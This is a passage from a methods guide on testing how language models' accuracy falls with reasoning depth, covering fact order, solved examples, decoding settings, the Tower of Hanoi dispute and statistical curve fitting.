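In seqBench, Ramezanali and colleagues found that completely shuffling the facts about a maze barely changed the success rates of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama-4 Maverick, or the length of their replies. Shuffling hurt performance more when the prompt also contained many distracting facts, but the distracting facts caused most of the decline.

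The most likely explanation is that their unshuffled list was not in order of use either. They describe the shuffle setting in one place as how random the fact order is and in another as how true and distracting facts are mixed. Neither description implies that the unshuffled facts follow the route. A solution of 40 to 60 actions uses only a few dozen of the maze's 1,599 connections. If the unshuffled list went through the grid row by row, for example, the model would have to search for nearly every fact in both versions, and shuffling would make the problem only slightly harder.

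The room names may also help. From room B4, the next room can only be A4, C4, B3 or B5, wherever the prompt mentions them, while an invented word like "kere" gives no hint about what follows from it. The models are also newer and write out their reasoning, but Chen and colleagues' models wrote their proofs step by step too, and stronger reasoning models have since failed on shuffled problems.

Some tests compare one random order with another, so they can't show the effect of sorting. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) described a queue of 4 to 1,024 people with sentences like "James is in front of Andrew" and asked whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. Reshuffling the sentences, which were already in random order, changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. A model can also answer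 the question without following the chain, because the person at the front appears in only one sentence, and that sentence alone gives the answer.

Their result still suggests that one random order is about as good as another. Wording mattered more. When they also rewrote every sentence the other way round, as in "Andrew is behind James", accuracy fell by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

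### Retests on reasoning models

Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, which gives them room to sort the facts themselves, but they still do worse on some shuffled problems. For example, Rameshkumar and colleagues' models failed on long chains unless the links were in path order.

Opedal, Shirakami and colleagues (2025), in *MathGAP*, found a large drop. Their generator writes word problems such as "Isabella has 17 apples. Lucy has 10 more apples than Isabella." It starts from a proof tree, in which the given sentences are the leaves, each deduction is a node above the facts it uses, and the answer is the root. The tester can set four properties of the tree:

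- The depth is the longest path from the root to a leaf.
- The width is the number of leaves, so it counts the given sentences and not the steps that a solver can do side by side.
- The shape is linear if each deduction uses at most one earlier result, and nonlinear if a deduction can combine two.
- The order of the sentences follows the solution by default, but the tester can change it.

Each extra level of depth roughly doubles the number of sentences in a nonlinear problem. A problem of depth 7 has 170 sentences and takes 127 deductions. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 76.5% of 400 such problems with the sentences in the default order. When the sentences were shuffled in 100 of these problems, it solved 5% of them and DeepSeek-R1 solved 11%.

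The default order helps a great deal. A solver that works through the sentences in order never has to keep track of more than about eight unfinished results. If the sentences are shuffled, it has to find the right one among 170 at nearly every step.

Some of the drop may come from answers cut off at the output limit, since a longer search uses more tokens. On problems in the default order, o1-preview solved only 0.25% with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 76.5% with a limit of 10,000. The shuffled problems had a limit of 25,000 tokens, but Opedal and colleagues don't report how many answers were cut off.

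A milder change, moving one sentence to the front of a six-sentence linear problem, also lowered accuracy compared with the default order. This happened with all five models in the test, including GPT-4o. The researchers expected accuracy to fall steadily the further the sentence moved, but it was lowest for sentences from the middle and higher for those from near the beginning or the end.

Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, tested four open reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-120B. Each problem was a list of either-or statements, and the model had to say whether they could all be true together and, if so, give an example. The researchers compared the generator's original order of statements with a random order. The difference was statistically significant for all four types of problem, but in one type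 the random order was easier. The generator had put related statements next to each other, and Es-sebbani and colleagues think these groups led the models to commit too early to a wrong structure.

They also moved one important statement to different places in the list. This had no significant effect, probably because the models often began by restating the problem as an unordered set of conditions. The order a generator produces is therefore not always the easy one, and a tester who wants a sorted version should order the facts by the steps of the solution.

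### How many solved examples, and how deep

A solved example shows a model the answer format, a method and a typical problem size. In 2022, Anil and colleagues reported that examples with written steps helped models solve problems longer than the examples. The same year, Zhou and colleagues used "algorithmic prompting", which spelled out the rules for every step in more detail. Dziri and colleagues found that scratchpad examples improved GPT-4's multiplication.

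MathGAP offers a more systematic comparison. Opedal and colleagues tested five models, from Llama3-8B to GPT-4o, with four kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Solved examples for a linear problem of depth 6 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | None |
| Simplest | 12 examples with a single step |
| Range | 12 examples of depths 1 to 5, in random order |
| Same depth | 12 examples as deep as the test problem |

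All the examples included written steps. The researchers drew new examples for each of the 400 problems in a test set, so that the results wouldn't depend on a single choice of examples.

No kind of prompt was consistently best. On the linear problems with increasing depth, examples reliably helped only GPT-3.5 Turbo. Examples covering a range of depths usually worked better than single-step examples, and often about as well as examples of the same depth as the question. Llama3-8B did worst with same-depth examples, because it often just remarked that it had received a series of examples instead of answering the question. Same-depth examples did help on the shallower nonlinear problems.

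The same experiments appeared to show that width is harder than depth. In the width test, the models had to add 7 to 11 amounts of fruit. MathGAP counts this as one step, but adding more amounts one after another also increases the depth, as with Patil and colleagues' sums of products.

Matching the examples to the tested depth also makes the prompt longer. The largest nonlinear problems, of depth 6, each take about 2,500 tokens with their solutions, so five examples add roughly 12,500 tokens, while single-step examples add very few. At the higher depths, the matched examples did not fit in the context windows of the Llama3 models and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

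Ramezanali and colleagues used the same three examples for every maze, with zero, one and three locked doors. The longest example solution has 18 entries, so most of their test problems were much longer than anything in the examples. The prompt stays the same length at every depth, but the test problems become less like the examples as depth increases. The second example lists its connections in the order of the route, while the third doesn't.

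The number of examples seems to matter mainly when there are few. Ramezanali and colleagues found that models did clearly better on seqBench with more than one example than with one or none. In preliminary tests on MathGAP, Opedal and colleagues found that the number had little effect. The results may differ because a seqBench answer is a list of actions in an unusual notation that a model has to learn from the prompt, while a MathGAP answer is a number.

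If the examples show only questions and answers, a model may copy that pattern and answer without reasoning. Examples with steps avoid this and make the model more likely to use the method the tester based the depth on. But neither solved examples nor written steps help on every task. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on rules with exceptions, such as "Birds fly". Solved examples helped some models modestly, but asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by 11 points on average among the models that had scored above 75% without it. Most of these questions take a single inference, so the results are weak evidence about long problems.

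A zero-shot prompt is a sensible default for reasoning models. Opedal and colleagues used one for o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, partly because of cost and partly because OpenAI recommended simple prompts for its model.

### A procedure

1. Write one template and use it for every problem. Fix the wording of each kind of fact, the place of the question and the answer format.
2. Have the generator save the facts in the order in which the solution uses them.
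3. For each problem, draw a random order and save the seed. Make a sorted and a shuffled version of the same problem, with any irrelevant facts in the same positions in both.
4. If the model needs solved examples, draw about 20 sets of three, with written steps and depths of 1, 2 and 3. Use the first set for the first problem at every depth, the second set for the second problem, and so on.
5. Start the curve at depth 4, so that every test problem is deeper than the examples. Run a zero-shot version too if the answer format allows it.
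6. Send some of the prompts twice without any change, to see how often the result changes by chance.
7. Plot the sorted and shuffled curves together, and report how many problems the model solved in both versions.

Step 3 keeps the irrelevant facts in place because sorting can show which facts matter. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 small models chains of lookups such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2. In the sorted version, the relevant lines come before the irrelevant ones, so a model could read the answer off the last relevant line. Chen and colleagues avoided this by mixing the irrelevant rules with the relevant ones.

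Tao used the same 50 orders, one of them sorted, for each of 100 problems. This design can separate hard orders from hard problems, but it takes 5,000 prompts per setting. One random order per problem is enough for most curves.

Steps 6 and 7 are necessary because average accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. In Jiang and Zhai's test, GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the original prompts and 72.0% on the reshuffled and partly reworded ones. But its answers changed from right to wrong on 278 problems and from wrong to right on 314, about a third of the total. The model's settings allowed random variation between runs, so some of these answers would have changed even with identical prompts. With 200 problems per depth, Jiang and Zhai put the margin of error on the share of matching answers at about 5 to 7 points.

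The shuffled curve should be the main result, because a sorted list can reveal the answer. The gap between the curves estimates how much accuracy the model loses when it has to find the facts. If the sorted curve follows p^N and the shuffled one falls faster, as GPT-4-turbo's did, the model can carry out the steps but has increasing trouble finding the next one. Some problems, such as following a list of moves on a grid, have no shuffled version.

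## Choosing decoding, reasoning budget and answer format

The same prompt can produce different accuracy-by-depth curves, depending on the tester's choice of rule for picking each token, number of answers to collect, limit on the model's reasoning and format for the final answer. In 2025, researchers disagreed publicly about whether reasoning models "collapse" on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and much of the dispute was about these choices.

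### How a model picks each token

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and the temperature T controls how strongly the draw favours the likely ones. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

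exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely token, so "temperature 0" is another name for greedy decoding. Nucleus sampling, or top-p sampling, samples only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.95.

Suppose the next digit should be 7, and at temperature 1 the model gives 7 a probability of 90%, 8 a probability of 7% and 1 a probability of 3%. The chance of each digit then depends on the method:

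| Method | 7 (correct) | 8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 90% | 7% | 3% |
| Temperature 1, nucleus threshold 0.95 | 92.8% | 7.2% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 99.3% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Small chances of a wrong token compound over a long answer, as errors per step do. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply in the Tower of Hanoi dispute, gives the example of a 10,000-token answer. If each token is right 99.99% of the time, the whole answer is right 37% of the time. At 99.9% per token, it is right less than 0.005% of the time.

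This calculation is too pessimistic for most outputs, because many tokens in written reasoning have harmless alternatives and a model can correct an earlier slip. Nucleus sampling also prevents slips wherever the model is confident. With a threshold of 0.95, a token with a probability of 99.9% is the only one kept, so the model always picks it. The calculation fits best when a model samples without a threshold and every token has to be right, as in a long list of moves.

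Greedy decoding prevents random slips but not systematic errors, in which the most likely token is wrong. Suppose a solution has one hard step, where the right token has a 40% probability and a wrong one has 60%. Greedy decoding fails every time, while sampling succeeds in 40% of runs if the model makes no other mistake. A tester can therefore run both on the same problems to see which kind of error is more common. If greedy decoding does much better, most errors are random slips.

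Repeated greedy runs on the same prompt give nearly identical answers, so they add almost no information, and the sample size is the number of different problems. With closed reasoning models, the tester often can't choose the temperature because the provider fixes it.

### One answer or a majority vote

Sun and colleagues measured how voting affects results on L0-Bench, their program-tracing test. It has 2,000 problems in four equal groups, with traces averaging 13, 80, 164 and 246 steps, and an answer counts only if every line is right. They ran each open model 31 times per problem. Most models used greedy decoding, so the variation between runs came from the prompt, which included four solved traces drawn at random from a pool of 64.

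The table gives the average accuracy of a single run, the accuracy of the most common complete trace among the 31, and the share of problems that at least one run solved:

| Model | Reasons before answering | Single run | Majority vote of 31 | At least one of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 91.5% | 97.4% | 97.9% |
| QwQ-32B | yes | 86.6% | 96.1% | 99.8% |
| QwQ-32B | no | 23.3% | 64.0% | 85.4% |
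| Llama-3.1-405B | no | 63.0% | 73.1% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | no | 50.4% | 66.0% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no | 11.3% | 22.8% | 44.1% |

The trace with the most votes wins, even without a majority. Correct traces of a problem are all identical, while wrong ones can differ in many places, so a correct trace can win with only a few votes. This is how QwQ-32B, with its reasoning turned off, went from 23% to 64% accuracy.

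In the best case, no two wrong answers agree, and the right answer wins if at least two of the 31 runs produce it. This happens about 50% of the time when a single run succeeds only 5% of the time. On an exponential curve, accuracy falls to 5% at a little over four times the 50% horizon, so voting could make the horizon four times as long without changing the model.

Voting helps less in practice than in the best case because errors repeat. It raised Llama-3.1-405B's accuracy from 63% to 73%, while the best case was nearly 100%. The model probably makes the same mistake in many runs, or fails almost every time on some problems and hardly ever on others. Sun and colleagues tried up to 1,024 votes with two Qwen models, and the gains levelled off after 32 to 64.

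The last column doesn't measure accuracy, because someone has to know the right answer already to pick it out. On a yes/no question, a model that guesses at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 31 tries.

The p^N baseline predicts the success of a single attempt, so it doesn't apply to voting on whole answers. The main curve should therefore use single answers, and a voted curve can show what a system using more compute would achieve. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that voting separately on every step, which is a different method, works well on some puzzles and badly on others.

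### Accuracy without written reasoning

Some testers ask for the answer alone, to save money or to see what a model can do without writing out its steps. This changes what the curve measures, because a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A late layer's result can reach the early layers only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back, so a long chain of dependent steps has to pass through written text.

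Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, make this argument precise. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations a model can carry out without producing an intermediate result that people can read, such as a written token. Each operation takes at most two numbers, so adding four numbers in pairs has a depth of two. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculated upper limits from 4,490 operations for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. The limit hardly depends on prompt length; for the largest model, doubling the prompt adds only 20 operations.

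These operations are individual additions and multiplications inside the network, and one reasoning step may take a great many of them. Testers can't tell from the limits how many reasoning steps a model can complete before it produces a token, so they have to measure that directly.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* provides such measurements for 13 models from 2025 and 2026. Because three-digit products are easy for most models without reasoning and five-digit ones are too hard, the main test used 1,000 four-digit multiplications, along with 1,000 nested calculations of five to seven operations, such as ((1 + 3) − (15 % 7)) × 2, where % gives the remainder. Each prompt included ten solved examples. These are some of the results:

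| Model | Four-digit multiplication | Nested calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 51.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0% | 23.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 23.2% |

The paper gives no scores for five-digit products. GPT-5.5 was nearly perfect on both tasks, so its limit probably lies beyond them. Qwen3.5-397B's results fit a depth limit, since a solver can compute the digit products of a multiplication in parallel but must do nested operations in order. The nested problems also include division and remainders, which may be harder in themselves.

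When the model answers without written reasoning, the accuracy curve mainly measures how long a chain of steps fits into the network's layers, and it should drop steeply once problems exceed that length. With written reasoning, the curve measures how reliably the model carries out successive steps, which is closer to what p^N describes. A tester should plot the two conditions separately and check that the model isn't mixing them, for example by answering short problems directly and reasoning only on long ones.

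It can be difficult to stop a model from reasoning. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to count before answering a nested calculation, 61% of its replies also contained reasoning. They discarded those replies, and the model scored 67.4% on the rest. When they wrote the counting into the prompt and started the reply with "Answer:", reasoning almost disappeared and the score was 57.0%. The first score was probably inflated because the discarded replies were for the harder problems. Some providers don't let users write the start of a reply, so the scores of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 may be inflated in the same way.

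Details that seem harmless can also affect scores. Putting the numbers from 1 to 100 between the question and the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's multiplication score from 71.8% to 81.8%, although the numbers have nothing to do with the problem. When the researchers ran Qwen3.5-397B on their own servers, it scored 0% on multiplication with no solved examples and 90.6% with ten. It scored 99.3% on the same problems through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to other companies' servers.

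Turning off the reasoning of a model trained to reason can also lower its accuracy for reasons unrelated to serial depth. On L0-Bench, this cut QwQ-32B's score from 86.6% to 23.3%, below the 50.4% of Qwen2.5-32B, a model of the same size that wasn't trained to reason. QwQ-32B wrote out every line of the trace with and without reasoning, so a shortage of serial depth doesn't explain the drop. With reasoning off, the model had less room to check its work and was working in a way it hadn't been trained for.

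### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, Apple, June 2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on this and three other puzzles. The models had to write out every move, and a program checked each one. The temperature was 1.0 and the output cap was 64,000 tokens. Each result was based on 25 samples per model and puzzle size, after a filter removed answers in the wrong format.

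Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight and was close to zero beyond that. The models also wrote less reasoning past this point, although they were mostly far below the cap. Adding the full solution method to the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current reasoning models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

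Lawsen replied within days, in a short comment written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, and made three main objections.

The first was about length. A tower of 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, and listing them at about 10 tokens each takes some 330,000 tokens. With a cap of 64,000 tokens, a model can list the moves for 12 disks but not for 13. The cap doesn't explain a collapse in accuracy at eight disks, where the list takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that models stop early by choice. In one replication, a model broke off its list "to avoid making this too long".

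The second objection was that some problems had no solution. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs, so even a perfect model would have scored zero on those problems.

Finally, Lawsen asked four models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models nearly always answered correctly in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. This shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry it out for thousands of moves. The program is also a textbook exercise that they had probably seen in training.

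In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the towers of more than 12 disks and the River Crossing problems with six or more pairs. They pointed out that models mostly failed River Crossing with three or more pairs, and that the three-pair solution has 11 moves. They also argued that the models made mistakes long before reaching the cap. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 to 50 out of 255.

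To test whether random slips caused the collapse, they also ran DeepSeek-R1 with greedy decoding (temperature 0) on their own servers. It failed at eight disks, whereas with sampling it solved 18.2% at eight and collapsed only at nine. In Blocks World, a block-stacking puzzle, it failed at four blocks with greedy decoding but solved 44.1% with sampling. If random slips had been the main cause, greedy decoding should have done better.

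The Hanoi part of this test is weaker than it looks. There is only one puzzle of each size, so greedy decoding produces essentially one answer per size. A model that succeeds 18% of the time would fail a single attempt about four times out of five. DeepSeek also recommends a temperature of 0.6 for R1, and neither setting was close to that. The sample size is unclear, because 18.2% isn't a possible score out of 25. It would fit 4 correct answers out of 22, which suggests the format filter removed some samples. If any of those were truncated answers, the reported accuracy is too high.

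Two later studies reran the puzzle in ways that address the length objection. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position it had reached. This kept every answer short, but the model still failed from about eight disks up, in ten trials per size. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble from four disks up and often moved back and forth without breaking any rules. On solvable River Crossing problems, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably handled up to 100 pairs when the boat held four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

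Su, Marques and colleagues (*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, 2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models a budget of 30,000 tokens for Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to eight disks. No answer was truncated, but accuracy still collapsed. They then let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time in a program that blocked illegal moves and showed the new position. The models failed on even smaller towers, often because they kept returning to earlier positions. Su and colleagues ran each model only once per condition and didn't vary the temperature, so the exact sizes at which the models fail are uncertain.

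The main observation survives. Models from 2025 usually couldn't write out a correct solution for more than about eight disks, even in answers far below the output cap. The results for impossible River Crossing problems and for towers too tall for the cap don't survive. The claim of a sudden collapse needs qualifying as well, because accuracy at a constant error rate also falls steeply when the horizontal axis is the number of disks. R1's 18.2% at eight disks corresponds to about 99.3% accuracy per move, which predicts the following:

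| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 81% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.1% |

With a 3% success rate, the chance of no successes in 22 attempts is about one half, so R1's score of zero at nine disks is not surprising. Dividing the task into short prompts, as Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did, doesn't change this prediction, because the model still has to get all 255 moves right.

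*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* has the same problem. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) report that accuracy drops abruptly on nine puzzles with newer models such as Gemini 3 Pro. They expect genuine reasoning to decline gradually with puzzle size, but their formula for the Tower of Hanoi, p^(2^n − 1), also drops abruptly as n grows.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 on a tower of 12 disks, but got past move 100 with 10. A constant error rate doesn't fully explain this, because the size of the tower wouldn't matter if every move were equally hard. The shorter reasoning on tall towers may be part of the reason, since the model's effort wasn't the same at every depth.

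### Output cap and answer format

A token cap that doesn't leave room for both the reasoning and the answer can push accuracy close to zero, as happened with o1-preview on MathGAP. A cap that grows with the problem can also distort the accuracy curve. Sun and colleagues allowed reasoning models 20 times the length of the correct trace, which is only about 2,000 tokens for the shortest group. The smallest reasoning model, with 7 billion parameters, wrote 3,344 tokens of reasoning on average and often did not reach an answer. It scored 3.8%, compared with 11.3% for an ordinary model of the same size.

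A better method is to run a few of the deepest problems with the provider's highest token cap, note how many tokens the longest answers use, and set one cap for all depths well above that.

The final answer should be as short as the scoring permits. A number or a line number stays short at any depth, while a list of moves grows with the problem and adds copying errors to reasoning errors. If the test requires every step, as L0-Bench does, a model can lose points for leaving out obvious steps. There, GPT-4o and o3-mini often skipped the last check of a loop's condition, and o3-mini scored only 60.6%.

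The instructions also have to match the scoring. Shojaee and colleagues asked models to solve Blocks World puzzles in the fewest moves, but their program accepted any valid solution. Lawsen pointed out that finding the shortest solution is much harder, so a model that followed the instructions may have done extra work that didn't improve its score.

### Settings to report

| Setting | What to report | Suggested default |
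|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider and date of the run | One provider for the whole curve |
| Temperature | Temperature and nucleus threshold, or that the provider fixes them | The developer's recommended values, plus a greedy run where possible |
| Samples | Number of different problems at each depth, answers per problem, and any voting or filtering | One answer per problem, with no answers removed |
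| Reasoning effort | Effort level or token budget, and the average number of tokens used at each depth | The same level at every depth, with a second curve at a higher level |
| Output cap | Number of tokens, and whether it includes the reasoning | One cap for all depths, set from a trial run on the deepest problems |
| Tools | Whether the model could run code, use a calculator or search | None, since a program can solve these problems at any depth |
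| Truncation rate | Share of answers cut off at each depth, and separately the share that stopped early | Near zero at every depth; otherwise raise the cap and run the test again |

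## Scoring the answers and fitting a curve

To turn the model's replies at each depth into a curve, the tester must first decide how to treat replies that contain no readable answer.

### Sorting the replies

A scoring program should read the final answer from one fixed place, such as the last line, and compare it exactly with the stored answer. It should also record why each incorrect or unusable reply failed. Chapra and colleagues sort replies into six groups: correct, wrong at some step, breaking a task rule, unreadable, truncated, and lost to a network error (which their program retries). Their parser looks for fixed text patterns and never repairs a reply. They checked 150 borderline replies by hand and found no wrong answers marked as correct and about 2% of correct answers marked as wrong.

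Testers disagree about how to score unreadable and truncated replies. Chapra and colleagues leave them out of the fit as missing data, while Sinha and colleagues count unreadable replies as wrong and report their share separately. Suppose 200 problems at one depth give 80 correct replies, 70 wrong ones, 10 unreadable ones and 40 truncated ones. Accuracy is 40% if the unreadable and truncated replies count as wrong and 53% if they are left out. The second figure is probably too high, because long replies, which are more likely to be truncated, tend to come from hard problems. A tester should report both figures.

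Unreadable replies can also hide other problems. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B often did its working in the answer field, writing a whole sum such as 39 + 51 = 90 where the instructions allowed only a number. In another test, all of Gemma 3 12B's late replies were unreadable because its context window was full.

If a reply lists each step, the tester can check the steps written before the output cap cut it off. An error at step 40 makes the reply wrong, even if the cutoff came at step 300. Shojaee and colleagues used this argument to defend their Tower of Hanoi results. If the steps before the cutoff contain no error, the model got that many steps right.

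The per-step error rate is then the number of first errors divided by the number of steps reached. If six replies complete 50 steps correctly, three go wrong at steps 10, 20 and 30, and one stops at step 40 without an error, the rate is 3 errors in 400 steps, or 0.75% per step. This estimate assumes that a cutoff has nothing to do with whether the next step would have been wrong. That isn't true if a model gives up on problems it can't solve, as Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suspected when replies got shorter on tall towers.

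### Correcting for guessing

If a model solves a share k of the problems and guesses on the rest with a chance rate g, its accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)g. Solving for k gives

k = (a − g) / (1 − g).

Correcting for chance can change a curve a great deal. *Logical Phase Transitions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on logic problems with a chance rate of one third. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.5% on the easiest group, 58.4% on the middle group and 39.4% on the hardest, which become 63%, 38% and 9% after correction. From the easiest group to the hardest, the raw score falls by about half, while the corrected score falls by a factor of seven.

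The formula assumes that guesses are spread evenly over the options, but many models default to one answer, such as "unprovable". On a yes/no test, the tester can correct for this by scoring the two kinds of problem separately, adding the two accuracies and subtracting 100%. A model that always gives the same answer then gets a corrected score of zero, because it scores 100% on one kind and 0% on the other. In Al-Negheimish and colleagues' test at depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracies were 3% and 91%, so its corrected score is −6%, which is within the margin of error of zero.

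Correcting for chance also widens the error bars by a factor of 1 / (1 − g). On yes/no questions the error bars double, so the tester needs four times as many problems for the same precision. Questions with numerical answers don't require these extra problems.

### How many problems at each depth

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard statistics for this kind of test. If a model answers a fraction *a* of *n* independent problems correctly, the standard error is √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*), and the 95% confidence interval is *a* ± 1.96 standard errors.

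| Problems at one depth | Margin when accuracy is 50% | Margin when accuracy is 10% or 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±15 points | ±9 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±6 points |
| 200 | ±7 points | ±4 points |
| 385 | ±5 points | ±3 points |

The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For a model that solves none of 40 problems, it gives a margin of zero, but a model with a true accuracy of 8% would also solve none of them about once in 28 tries. Chapra and colleagues use an exact method (the Clopper-Pearson interval), which gives an upper limit of 8.8% for this case.

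Comparing two depths takes more problems than measuring one. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, includes a function that calculates how many problems a test needs to detect a given gap 80% of the time. By the usual formula for two separate samples, distinguishing 50% accuracy from 40% takes roughly 390 problems at each depth, and distinguishing 60% from 40% takes about 95. A fitted curve needs fewer problems at each depth because it uses the results from all depths together.

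Several answers to the same problem are not independent, so the tester can't count them as extra problems. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each problem and calculating the standard error from those averages. If difficulty is spread evenly, from problems the model never solves to problems it always solves, two answers per problem reduce the variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number can reduce it by more than two thirds. Forty problems with ten answers each then give about the same precision as 100 problems with one answer each. At 50% accuracy, the margin is ±10 points, but treating the 400 answers as independent would give ±5.

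The spread between repeated runs is also a poor guide to the error in a score. In *LongReasonArena*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran the reasoning model QwQ on the same 514 problems with different random seeds. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.9 points, but the standard error of a single run is 2.2 points, because it also includes the variation that comes from which problems were chosen for the test.

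Problems that share material also need care because their results are not independent. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. ProLong asks two questions about each program, so its independent unit is the program. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this can shift the average score and increase the differences between problems.

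If two models answer the same problems, the tester should calculate the difference between their scores on each problem, and then the standard error of the average difference. Both models tend to get the same problems wrong, so this standard error is smaller than the one for separate samples.

### Fitting p^N

The simplest way to fit an exponential, drawing a straight line through the logarithms of the accuracies, works badly here. An accuracy of zero has no logarithm, and when accuracy is near zero, one more correct answer changes the logarithm a lot.

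Maximum likelihood avoids both problems. For each candidate value of p, the tester calculates how probable the observed results would be and keeps the value that makes them most probable. If the model got c of n problems right at depth N, and the formula predicts an accuracy of q, the quantity to maximise is the sum over all depths of

c ln q + (n − c) ln(1 − q).

For the plain baseline, q = p^N. For a test with a chance rate g, q = g + (1 − g)p^N, which corrects for guessing within the fit and so avoids negative scores. Only p is unknown, so a program can try values from 0.5 to 1 in small steps.

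Chapra and colleagues fit p this way. For the confidence interval, they use the fitted curve to simulate 2,000 new sets of results, fit each one, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the fitted values of p. This interval accounts only for random variation in the results. If the curve has the wrong shape, so do the simulated results, and the interval can be narrow and still miss the true value.

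If accuracy at depth N follows p^N, its Nth root should be about the same at every depth, which gives a quick check of the curve's shape.

### Adding recovery

The baseline assumes that one wrong step always makes the final answer wrong, but a model may notice a mistake and correct it, or a second mistake may cancel the first. Dziri and colleagues allow for this in a proof about repeating the same operation. Let s_n be the chance that the model's result is right after n steps. Let e be the chance that the next result is wrong when the previous one was right, and c the chance that the next result is right when the previous one was wrong.

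The result after step n can be right in two ways. Either the previous result was right and the model made no error, or the previous result was wrong and the model recovered:

s_n = (1 − e) s_(n−1) + c (1 − s_(n−1)) = (1 − e − c) s_(n−1) + c.

Accuracy stops changing when s_n equals s_(n−1). Setting both to f gives the floor,

f = c / (c + e).

Subtracting f from both sides shows that the distance to the floor shrinks by the factor 1 − e − c at every step. Since the model starts from a correct state, s_0 = 1 and

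s_n = f + (1 − f)(1 − e − c)^n.

Dziri and colleagues define c as the highest possible chance of recovery, so in their paper this curve is an upper limit on accuracy. For a fit, c is simply a second unknown. With e = 0.02 and c = 0.005, the floor is 20%:

| Steps | Without recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 82% |
| 50 | 36% | 43% |
| 100 | 13% | 26% |
| 200 | 2% | 21% |

Recovery raises the 50% horizon only from 34 steps to 39. Its effect is mainly visible at depths several times greater than the horizon, so a test that stops near the horizon can't detect it.

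Dziri and colleagues argue that c is usually tiny. If a step has m possible results and errors are spread evenly over them, c is about e/m. The floor is then 1/(m + 1), close to the accuracy of guessing. A floor well above that therefore needs another explanation, such as the model checking its work.

### The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark

Chapra and colleagues published this benchmark in June 2026, but its five models date from around early 2025. It has three tasks:

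- **Grid:** the model applies rotations, corner swaps and row shifts to a 3 × 3 grid of digits.
- **Variables:** the model keeps track of seven variables that must always hold different digits.
- **Alliances:** each step adds an alliance or rivalry among ten people, and the model has to update every relationship that follows from it.

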